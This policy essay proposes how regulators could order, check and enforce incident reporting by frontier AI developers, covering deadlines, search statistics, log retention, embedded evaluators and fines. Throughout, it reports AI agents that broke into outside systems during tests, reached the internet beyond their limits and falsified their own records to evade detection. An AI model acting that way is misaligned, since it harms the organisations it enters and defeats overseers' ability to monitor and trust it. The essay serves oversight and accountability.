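Much of the published work concerns AI systems already in use. Sidhu and colleagues, for example, deliberately exclude pre-release testing from their monitoring guidelines. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that a developer might earn an exemption from mandatory reporting by testing a model thoroughly before release and publishing a summary. That exemption now looks unwise, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 were taking a test at the time.

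An order could cover models that a company uses only internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) compares two ways of reporting on such models. A developer can describe them in the document it publishes with each new release, which is convenient but may leave out uses unrelated to that release, such as ongoing research. A separate periodic report gives a fuller picture but takes more work. Neither report would come soon enough in an emergency, but a developer that already keeps a list of its internal models can answer an order faster.

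Tests are supposed to provoke bad behaviour, so if every failure in a sandbox counted, a busy laboratory might have to report thousands a day. The order could cover only failures that go beyond the limits of a test. If it applied at every stage from training to public release, developers would have no reason to argue over whether a model was "on the market".

Outside evaluators complicate this because they may have the logs while the developer has the model. AISI, for example, contained its incident six days before telling OpenAI about it. A developer should have to pass on what evaluators have told it and name them, so that the regulator can question them directly. Existing laws seldom combine accounts from different parties. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined rules in the EU and 19 countries that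 host no frontier developer. Every reporting duty it found requires one party to report on what that party controls.

### Whose knowledge starts the clock

An order sets its own deadlines for the first answers. But a developer will keep finding cases as it searches, so the order also has to specify how soon the developer must report each new one.

If the deadline runs from "discovery", a company can argue that it discovered an incident only when its investigators were sure. In the Hugging Face case, that would be 20 July. If the deadline runs from "reason to suspect", the date could be 27 June, when on-call staff saw agents using an internal system as a message board. The date also depends on whose suspicion counts. A company has an incentive to keep executives uninformed if only their suspicion counts, but if every employee's does, a junior engineer's passing worry could trigger the deadline.

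A reasonable middle course is to count suspicions held by people whose job is to notice problems, such as on-call responders and the security, safety and alignment teams. An alert could also count as a suspicion if nobody has resolved it within a fixed time. For OpenAI, that limit could be the 30 minutes its responders now have to show that a severe alert was false, so the company would not need a second procedure.

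An early start will produce some false alarms. The Frontier Model Forum's main worry about deadlines, however, is that regulators may set them on the assumption that developers have finished analyzing the cause. The order can avoid this by not asking for the cause at first.

An order should also ask for more than one date. Sidhu and colleagues note that the European Commission's template asks when an incident started, when the company detected it and when it ended, but that "end" could mean the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. A regulator would learn more from four dates: when the agent first acted, when the first alert came, when an employee first suspected a problem, and when a senior manager heard about it. From the intervals between them, the regulator could tell whether the company was slow to notice the problem or slow to pass the news on.

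### What the answer should contain

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) was written for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. It sets out 29 items for incident reports, selected from 88 candidates. Seven are compulsory: a title, a description, the AI system's link to the incident, details of whoever is reporting, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The date, the model's name and version, its developer and the number of people affected are optional. This makes sense for a form that any member of the public may fill in, and authorities can make more items compulsory. An emergency order should require a developer to name the models involved, because it knows its own models.

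| Design | Near misses | Contents of a report | Figures on the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon and Frase | Compulsory | Harm and its severity, technical documents, people affected, safeguards, response | None |
| Perset and colleagues | The form accepts hazards; countries decide | 29 items, 7 of them compulsory | None |
| Bommasani and colleagues | Start with defined harms | Left to the regulator | None |
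| Frontier Model Forum | Mostly voluntary | Left open | None |
| Sidhu and colleagues | Left open | First report: system, use, harm, rough numbers, suspected causes | Developers record false and missed alerts |
| EU code of practice | Only if the developer judges that they undermine its case for the model's safety | Timeline, harm, people affected, chain of events, model's role, fixes, root cause | None |

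The entry for the code's contents follows a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The code also requires signatories to watch the news, research papers and incident databases for cases they have missed.

The most useful suggestion for an emergency is to mark each answer as known, estimated or unknown, as Sidhu and colleagues propose. Officials can then quickly see which facts are firm enough to act on. A shared reference number links the first report to later ones, so a changed figure is easy to trace.

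The order needs a detailed question about containment. Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that stopping an agent in one place may leave it running in another. He had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 he kept, the models found that nobody had stopped the system. A developer that answers "we have ended the test" may be telling the truth while copies of the agent, stolen passwords or files on other companies' servers remain active. The regulator should ask for a list of every place where the activity could continue and who can shut each one down.

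### The search statistics

For an AI developer's logs, the correction for coverage and recall also has to allow for records the company has deleted. A regulator therefore needs four numbers for a first estimate: how many records the company created, what share it has deleted, what share of the rest it has searched, and the search's recall. If *d* is the share deleted, *c* the share of surviving records searched and *r* the recall, then

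true cases ≈ cases found / ((1 − d) × c × r)

Suppose a developer finds 18 cases after deleting 25% of its records and searching 40% of the rest with a method that catches 60% of cases. The estimated total is 18 / (0.75 × 0.4 × 0.6) = 100 cases. If the developer had not disclosed the deletions, the regulator would have estimated 75.

The company should count records in runs. OpenAI gave the size of its search as roughly 50 petabytes, but one long run can take up as much space as thousands of short ones, so a company that has searched half the bytes may have searched far fewer than half the runs. The company should also say how it chose which runs to search first, since the formula assumes that the unsearched runs are similar to them.

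Recall, the share of actual cases that a search finds, is the number a developer is least likely to have ready. If the developer tests its search with planted cases, those will probably resemble cases it already understands. The order should therefore ask what the planted cases looked like and whether any involved an agent falsifying its own records, as some agents did in the Hugging Face attack.

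The regulator should ask separately about the monitors that watch agents as they work. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those incidents were failures of all kinds, so the figure is only weak evidence about rogue agents. But it is a reason to ask how many cases customers, victims and employees reported, and to make the company search their complaints too.

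### Keeping the logs

The first instruction in any order should be to stop deleting records, because a company can improve a poor search only if the records still exist. Perez surveyed forty laws and other instruments on AI and found that none fully specifies what companies must preserve after stopping a system.

An order can preserve only records that still exist when it arrives, so companies need a minimum retention period in place before anything goes wrong. In 2026, OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents 55 days after a team first saw agents reaching the internet. A company that deletes logs after 30 days would have lost the earliest logs by then. The oldest incident that OpenAI disclosed that September was about 11 months old, so keeping logs for a year would have covered both cases.

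The cost depends on whether the company only has to store the logs or also has to read them. The prices in this example are hypothetical. At two cents per gigabyte a month, storing 50 petabytes would cost $12 million a year. A slower archive at a tenth of a cent would cost $600,000 a year. If all 50 petabytes are text, an AI model might read them for ten cents per million tokens, the word fragments that models process. At four bytes per token, the logs contain 12.5 quadrillion tokens, and reading them once would cost $1.25 billion.

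Under these assumptions, reading everything costs about a hundred times as much as storing it for a year at the higher price. Real logs are very repetitive, which would reduce both figures. Still, a regulator can reasonably require a company to keep everything but read only part of it. The company can start with its network logs, which list the connections each agent made and take up much less space than full transcripts, then read the suspicious runs and a random sample of the others.

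Privacy is a better objection to long retention than cost. Logs of customers' conversations may contain medical or financial details, but Sidhu and colleagues acknowledge that keeping less of this data makes incidents harder to trace. Internal tests and training runs usually involve fewer customers, so keeping their logs for a long time does less harm. For customer-facing products, a company could keep records of the agent's actions for a year and delete the text of conversations sooner, unless an alert or an order requires the company to keep it. The company should store all these logs in a form that reveals tampering, particularly if the agents themselves may be able to edit them.

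### Who should receive the information

A full answer to an order may describe unrepaired flaws, which could help an attacker. Bommasani and colleagues recommend giving advance notice of specific vulnerabilities to those who can fix them, and letting agencies keep reports confidential while sharing anonymised findings with other developers. An order can apply this advice by asking for technical details in a separate annex, sent through a secure channel. Working passwords and attack code should stay with the company, where officials can inspect them if necessary.

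The organisations an agent has reached need to hear from the developer directly. They can change passwords and check their own logs, and what they find gives the regulator a second source. A useful notice gives the times the agent was active, the accounts and network addresses it used, what it did and whom to call. It should go to a security contact, not a general inbox like the one OpenAI used to warn the Australian government.

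Deciding which government should receive the report is harder. Schwab and colleagues found 27 provisions on reporting serious AI incidents in the twenty jurisdictions they studied, but only three of these provisions set both a deadline and a consequence for missing it. Ten jurisdictions had no reporting duty of their own. Several others use a reporting channel from another field, such as financial crime or data protection. This is quick to set up, but an AI incident that involves no suspicious payment or leaked personal data may not trigger a duty to report. Schwab and colleagues also found no body whose job is to combine reports from different developers.

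The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, proposed a cross-border system with six pillars in a 2026 report. The Berkman Klein Center's *The Case for Cross-Border AI Incident Infrastructure* (2026) quotes the nonprofit's argument that existing ways of sharing and responding to cross-border AI risks are inadequate. Caio Machado, a co-author, also worked on the comparison of twenty jurisdictions, so the two are not independent. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, he and Francesca Gomez add that international triggers work only if it is clear who has which data at each stage of an incident.

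A single global office would spare developers filling in many forms, but governments may not trust it with details of unrepaired flaws. Authorities could probably agree sooner on a shared form and one reference number per incident. The developer would send the same answer to each authority, and one of them would lead on follow-up questions. The EU has already moved in this direction by having some AI providers report directly to the AI Office instead of to individual member states. Whoever receives the reports also needs staff to act on them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites evidence that only a small fraction of reported AI incidents lead to any visible response.

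### A model order

In this invented case, a hosting company tells a regulator early on Monday that an AI agent has entered its servers, apparently from a developer's test environment. The regulator sends this order:

> **To the chief executive. Issued Monday, 09:00, under [legal power].**
>
> 1. **Records.** Stop deleting agent transcripts, network logs, alerts and related staff messages dated 1 June or later. Tell your contractors to do the same.
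> 2. **Events.** Report every run since 1 June in which one of your agents entered or changed an outside system without permission, or disabled, deceived or bypassed a control. Include unreleased and internal models, training runs and tests by outside evaluators. Count failed attempts separately.
> 3. **By Tuesday, 09:00.** State which models and versions took part, which organisations they reached, how many cases you have confirmed, what you have stopped, where the activity could continue, and what you do not know. Do not wait to find the cause.
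> 4. **By Thursday, 09:00.** State how many runs took place, how many records you have deleted, how many you have searched and how you chose them, and how you tested the search. Include a random sample. Estimate the total number of cases, with a range.
> 5. **Within 30 days.** Update every figure and explain the cause. Give the dates of the first act, the first alert, the first suspicion by an employee and the first report to a senior manager.
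> 6. **Certainty.** Mark each answer known, estimated or unknown. If you learn that a figure is wrong by a third or more, correct it within 12 hours. Report any new organisation within 24 hours of suspecting that an agent reached it.
> 7. **Warnings.** Notify the security contact of each affected organisation within 24 hours of identifying it.
> 8. **Sensitive details.** Send these only through [secure channel]. Leave out working passwords and attack code.
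> 9. **Responsibility.** Name two people we can call at any hour. An officer must certify that the Tuesday and Thursday answers are the best available, and swear that the 30-day answer is complete after a diligent search.

The developer's answers might develop like this:

| | First day | Third day | Thirtieth day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | One unreleased model (known); others unknown | Two versions of that model (known) | The same two; no cases found in other models |
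| Organisations reached | 3 confirmed | 8 confirmed | 41 confirmed |
| Containment | Test stopped; stolen passwords may still work | Six of the eight have changed their passwords | No activity since the second day, according to all available logs |
| Cause | Unknown | Probably a network setting (estimated) | A network setting, and an alert that staff dismissed (known) |
| Runs since 1 June | About 2 million (estimated) | 2 million (known) | 2 million (known) |
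| Records deleted | Unknown | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Records searched | 20,000, all from one test | Those, plus a random 178,000 others | All 1.8 million that survive |
| Recall | Unknown; company assumes at least 50% | 60% (30 of 50 planted cases) | 90% (180 of 200 planted cases) |
| Confirmed cases | 9 | 15 | 90 |
| Estimated total | 9 to 1,800 | About 130 (45 to 340) | About 110 (100 to 125) |

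The first day's upper figure is a worst case. If the search caught only half the cases, the test contained 18 cases in 20,000 runs, and two million runs at the same rate would contain 1,800.

By the third day, the company has searched a random tenth of the other surviving runs and found six more cases. If the search finds 60% of cases, that suggests 6 / (0.1 × 0.6) = 100 cases in those runs, in addition to 15 in the original test and about 11 in the deleted records. The range is still wide because the sample contained only six known cases and the company has tested its search on only 50 planted ones.

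If a search that finds 90% of cases has confirmed 90 by the thirtieth day, the surviving records contain about 100. The deleted records probably contained another ten, assuming agents misbehaved as often in the deleted runs as in the ordinary ones. If they misbehaved five times as often, the total would be about 150 instead of 110, and searching the company's records further could not show which total is right.

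The estimates give the regulator a fairly good idea of the scale by Thursday, although the confirmed count rises tenfold in a month. To outsiders, that rise might look like a worsening crisis or a company that had been hiding cases.

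## How reporting by AI developers could be enforced

The developer in the invented case answered every question, but a real one might have strong reasons not to. It holds nearly all the logs, so it can usually guess how likely anyone else is to find out about an incident. It may also be worth so much that disclosure would cost it far more than any fixed fine. And if it doesn't know what its own agents did, as may happen, a penalty for silence can't make it report that information.

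### What the fines can achieve

Suppose disclosure would cost a developer $50 million in lost customers and legal fees, and that a developer caught hiding the event loses the same amount and also pays a fine of F million dollars. By the reporting inequality, it has reason to report an event it knows about if the chance of discovery, p, satisfies

p ≥ 50 / (50 + F)

Suppose reporting an incident would cost a developer $50 million, and hiding it would cost the same amount plus a fine if it were discovered. With California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation, reporting is cheaper only if the chance of discovery is at least 98%. If the chance is 30%, staying silent costs $15.3 million on average. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or $600 million for a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, so an 8% chance of discovery is enough to make reporting cheaper.

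The table shows the lowest chance of discovery at which reporting is cheaper than not reporting. The middle column assumes that the European Commission imposes a tenth of its maximum fine.

| Cost of disclosure | Fine of $1 million | Fine of $60 million | Fine of $600 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 98% | 45% | 8% |
| $1 billion | 99.9% | 94% | 63% |

A cost of $1 billion is plausible. A company worth $1 trillion would lose that much if bad news lowered its value by 0.1%.

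These figures probably overstate a developer's incentive to hide an incident, because customers and officials often react worse to concealment than to the incident itself. Cruise lost far more from its suspended permits than from its fines, and such losses work like a larger fine. Still, a fine capped at $1 million adds almost nothing to a developer's other reasons to report. Raising the cap requires a new law, but a regulator may be able to act sooner to make discovery more likely.

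### Finding incidents without the developer's help

Organisations that an agent has broken into are the most obvious source of evidence. They can see their own systems, and they have less reason than the developer to protect its reputation. But they may not report what they find, or may tell the wrong office. According to HeadTopics, the Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry that it had opened no investigation into the OpenAI agent that entered government health websites, because nobody had formally reported a crime. A regulator should therefore give victims one place to report, and should compare their accounts with the developers' notices. In July, OpenAI and Hugging Face each had part of the evidence for days before they combined it.

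Outside researchers found the agents on DseWiki by searching the public web, but they cannot search a company's private logs. Evaluators who have worked inside a company know more, and a regulator can question them. According to Mint, the Federal Trade Commission planned in September to demand information from the evaluator METR as well as from developers. A regulator can use an evaluator's answers to check the developer's, though a developer that expects this may show its evaluators less.

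Random audits of logs can uncover incidents that nobody outside the company has noticed. The larger the fine for hiding an incident, the fewer logs an auditor has to read. Mint reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found that its models had hacked into three organisations. Suppose each break-in involved one run, and Anthropic had hidden all three. An auditor reading about 3,700 random runs would have had an 8% chance of finding at least one. If disclosure costs $50 million and the fine is $600 million, that chance is enough to make reporting cheaper than hiding the break-ins. With a $1 million fine, the auditor would have needed a 98% chance, which means reading about 103,000 runs, or nearly three-quarters of them. Both figures assume that the auditor recognises every break-in and that nobody has deleted or altered the logs.

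Small audits work better for faults that affect a whole category of records. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to stop models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on the contractor chats from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this in a risk report in August. An auditor who had opened a handful of the chats and checked whether the filters had run would probably have found the fault within an hour.

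### What outside evaluators can check

An evaluator can also examine a developer's reasoning, and METR's work on Anthropic in autumn 2026 shows how much this depends on access. In its August report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published on 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought this rating was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the report's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

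The reviewers worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report. It included examples missing from the public version, which led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. An outside reviewer with access to the internal version can check whether the evidence supports the conclusion and whether the public version is more favorable than the internal one. But if Anthropic had left an incident out of both versions, a reviewer who saw nothing else would have had no way to notice.

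METR saw much more for a separate study of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. It had access to internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed staff, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. With that access, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

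Wider access came with tighter limits on publication. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers catch up. METR could disclose that there had been redactions and whether its findings depended on them, which at least warns readers. A regulator could do better by requiring an unredacted copy in confidence, since it could act on the findings without publishing training methods.

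### Evaluators who stay

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, first proposed in September that evaluators remain inside every frontier AI company. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, describes an outside team with ongoing access similar to an employee's, which would check whether the company follows its stated safety practices and report incidents. In an essay on 30 November, Amodei made embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation.

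Such people would make hiding a known incident much riskier. They could read the internal channels where staff discuss an alert, and might notice when a public account leaves something out. They would be less useful for incidents that nobody at the company has detected, unless they ran their own searches.

Anthropic began by giving six METR researchers this kind of access in October, and compared them to bank examiners. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replied that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," as quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He said large banks have whole teams of examiners and decades of established procedure, while six people would spend most of their time keeping up with documents. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that the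 companies are providing the full access they promised, because they have intellectual property to protect.

Critics also question METR's independence. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), a hostile article in a conservative outlet, lists personal and professional ties between people connected to METR and Anthropic's leaders. Donations fund METR, and it takes no payment for its assessments, but developers give it access and free use of their models, as Scripps News reports. Its autumn reviews were unflattering to Anthropic. Even so, a company should not choose its own examiners. British financial regulators already appoint or approve outside experts, who are paid by the firm under review. An AI regulator could do the same and rotate the teams.

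For enforcement, it matters most whom the evaluators report to. If they need the company's permission to report an incident, they add little to the company's own reporting. The law should let them report directly to the regulator, and require them to do so when they see an incident that an order covers.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators depend on employees who will talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for breaking its policies on sensitive information. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

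The researchers dispute OpenAI's account. Korbak said the company told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was his job and that the company gave him no further details, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI models open to monitoring. In a joint letter, the three said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

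OpenAI denies this. In a statement included in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said it had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described and had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It also said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. It did not explain the further breach, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A developer does have legitimate secrets, and a researcher acting in good faith can still send an evaluator too much information.

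Whichever account is right, the dismissals may make other employees more cautious. The three researchers feared that OpenAI's communication about their departure had already discouraged open disagreement. An employee who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it, and may pass every question from an evaluator to a lawyer.

A clear legal right would reduce this uncertainty. Employees could use a secure channel to give a designated evaluator or the regulator anything relevant to an order, regardless of their contract. If a company dismissed an employee who had been in contact with either, it would have to explain its reasons to the regulator in confidence. It could still fire an employee who sent secrets to a competitor.

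Some employees resign and speak publicly instead. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left around the same time and warned that AI companies were not being nearly careful enough, according to thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. A general warning like this can persuade legislators, but an investigator needs a date, a system and a log to look for, and a confidential channel is better suited to providing those details.

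### Should reporting protect a company from penalties?

India's AI governance guidelines favour keeping incident reporting separate from punishment, so that companies have less reason to hide mistakes. Australia's planned law is likely to be narrower and give some protection to companies that report in time.

The opposing worry is that a company could be careless, file its report promptly and escape the consequences. Amodei shares some of this concern, although his company could benefit from such protection. In his November essay, as quoted by Mowshowitz, Amodei argues that AI companies should be responsible for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, and that complying with AI legislation should not shield them from liability. Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said it should never be possible to argue that someone "did not know the computer was loaded".

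The two sides are partly talking about different penalties. A safe harbour can waive the regulator's fine and still let victims sue, which answers much of the concern about negligence. But it may then be too weak to change what companies do. If disclosure costs a developer $50 million and the fine for the incident is $1 million, waiving the fine saves the developer about 2% of the total. Waiving a $600 million fine would save it much more, so legislators who want a safe harbour to work have to raise the penalties first.

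The law could also stop a regulator from using a truthful first report as evidence for a fine. The regulator and the victims could still prove their cases with logs and testimony. This protection would help most on the first day, when engineers are guessing and lawyers want them to say nothing.

Some American officials would rely more on existing laws. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, rejects the idea that agents simply "break loose" and says responsibility can lie with the developer or with the user who instructs them, Mint reports. President Trump has said existing laws can be used to hold AI companies responsible for harm. Courts and agencies can act under those laws now, which is a good practical reason to use them. But a victim can only sue a developer it has identified, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing whose agents were behind it. In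 Australia, the agent that opened private Medicare files broke no law. Liability gives companies a reason to prevent harm, but someone still has to find out what happened.

### A graded scheme

A regulator could combine these ideas in a scheme that separates ignorance from concealment:

| What the developer does | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Marks an answer as unknown, explains why and says when it expects to know | No penalty |
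| Corrects an honest error promptly | No penalty |
| Misses a deadline | Daily fine of up to 5% of average daily turnover |
| Knowingly omits or misstates a fact the order asked for | Fine of up to 3% of yearly turnover |
| Cannot yet give a reliable upper limit on the number of incidents | Limits on the affected models until it can |

A developer could abuse the first rule by calling every awkward fact unknown. The regulator should therefore ask what the developer has done to find out, and set a date after which "unknown" counts as late unless the developer has a good reason. Evaluators can check whether anyone at the company already had the answer.

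For a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, the daily fine could reach about $2.7 million. If the developer would gain $50 million by not reporting an incident until after a product launch 20 days away, the fines would come to about $55 million, just enough to make waiting unprofitable. For a more valuable launch, the fine would have to rise each day.

The heaviest fine should apply when a developer leaves out facts, not when it misinterprets them. Anthropic once wrote to Congress that incidents in which its models hacked other organisations were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked this back, and Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter better, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Under this scheme, a developer could offer such an interpretation without risking a fine if it also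 reported what its models had done. If mistaken interpretations were fined, companies would stop offering explanations until they were certain.

A developer can also meet the wording of a duty with a document its managers do not use. Critics accuse Anthropic of writing a weaker safety framework for legal compliance alongside its main policy, though Amodei says the company needs the flexibility. In an emergency, the regulator should ask for the incident log and messages staff are working from, as well as the developer's prepared answer.

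### Limits on the affected models

The measure in the last row of the table is a precaution, so the regulator would not have to prove that anyone lied. New York closed Signature Bank on a similar basis. A developer that cannot tell the regulator whether its agents have entered ten systems or a thousand has no way to show that it is safe to keep running them in the same way.

The limit could cover only some uses of a model. According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic responded to its own incidents by temporarily stopping many tests that give models internet access and monitoring the remaining web-search tests in real time. A regulator could order the same. It could also keep an affected model out of AI research. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic already bars new models that advance the frontier from helping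 to build future ones for 14 days, except in safety work, and Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. His waiting period would apply to new models whether or not anything had gone wrong, but it shows that a developer can restrict one use of a model while allowing others.

Limits have a serious drawback, because they make reporting more expensive. Suppose a limit costs the developer $200 million, whether it reports the incident or someone else reveals it. Reporting would then cost $250 million, including the original $50 million for disclosure. Being caught would cost that $250 million plus a $600 million fine, or $850 million in total. The chance of discovery would have to be at least 29%, up from 8% without the limit, for reporting to be cheaper than staying silent.

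The regulator can undo most of this by being more lenient with companies that come forward. If a company that reports an incident loses $40 million from a narrow limit, and one that hid it loses $400 million from a full suspension, the required chance falls to 9%. The developer should also be able to get the limit lifted through its own work, for example by searching a random sample of its logs and testing how many planted cases the search finds. A low estimate alone should not be enough, because the company would just supply one.

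### Due process, expertise and reach

A power to restrict models can be misused, and the use of one has already caused a dispute in the United States. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and full access did not return until 1 July. Perez notes that the government neither published the directive nor stated its legal basis. Anthropic accepted that officials should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

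A reporting law could require the regulator to give written reasons for any limit it places on a developer, and to apply the limit only to the models and uses involved. The limit could expire after 14 days unless the regulator justifies an extension. An independent judge should hear an appeal within days, because a ruling that comes months later cannot undo a missed launch. Fines can wait for a full hearing because they can still be collected afterward.

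Some critics doubt that officials could use such powers well. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that Amodei's plan depends on a regulator that nobody has made trustworthy, and that rules only large laboratories can afford to follow would protect those laboratories from competition. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want governments to understand automated AI research better without creating a regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused. A regulator that enforces reporting needs less expertise than one that decides whether a model is safe. Statisticians and auditors can do much of the work of judging whether a search was random and whether an estimate follows from it. Setting limits on models requires more technical knowledge, which is a reason to keep those limits brief and to let outside evaluators examine the evidence.

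Expertise is of little use without legal authority. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions, none of which hosts a frontier developer. Only 22% of the relevant provisions in those jurisdictions are in binding law, and almost every body that evaluates models lacks the power to act on its findings.

These countries also have to deal with companies they can't license or tax. A government can make answering its orders a condition of selling to its public agencies or operating in its market, and it can question local businesses that run the model. It can also ask for a copy of whatever the developer has filed in California or Brussels. A country with a small market has less leverage, because a developer may prefer to leave. If a company has no local customers or assets, it can ignore a fine, and the only dependable way to get the information is with help from the developer's home regulator.

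Reporting is even harder to enforce for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their developer can report on its own training and tests, but it usually has no logs of what other people's copies do. An order about a failure in use therefore has to go to whoever ran the agent, or to the cloud company that rented out the computers. Perez proposes an emergency power to interrupt AI systems at the infrastructure level, which could stop copies in large data centres but not those on private machines. For copies on private machines, the regulator would depend almost entirely on reports from the organisations whose systems the agent had entered.
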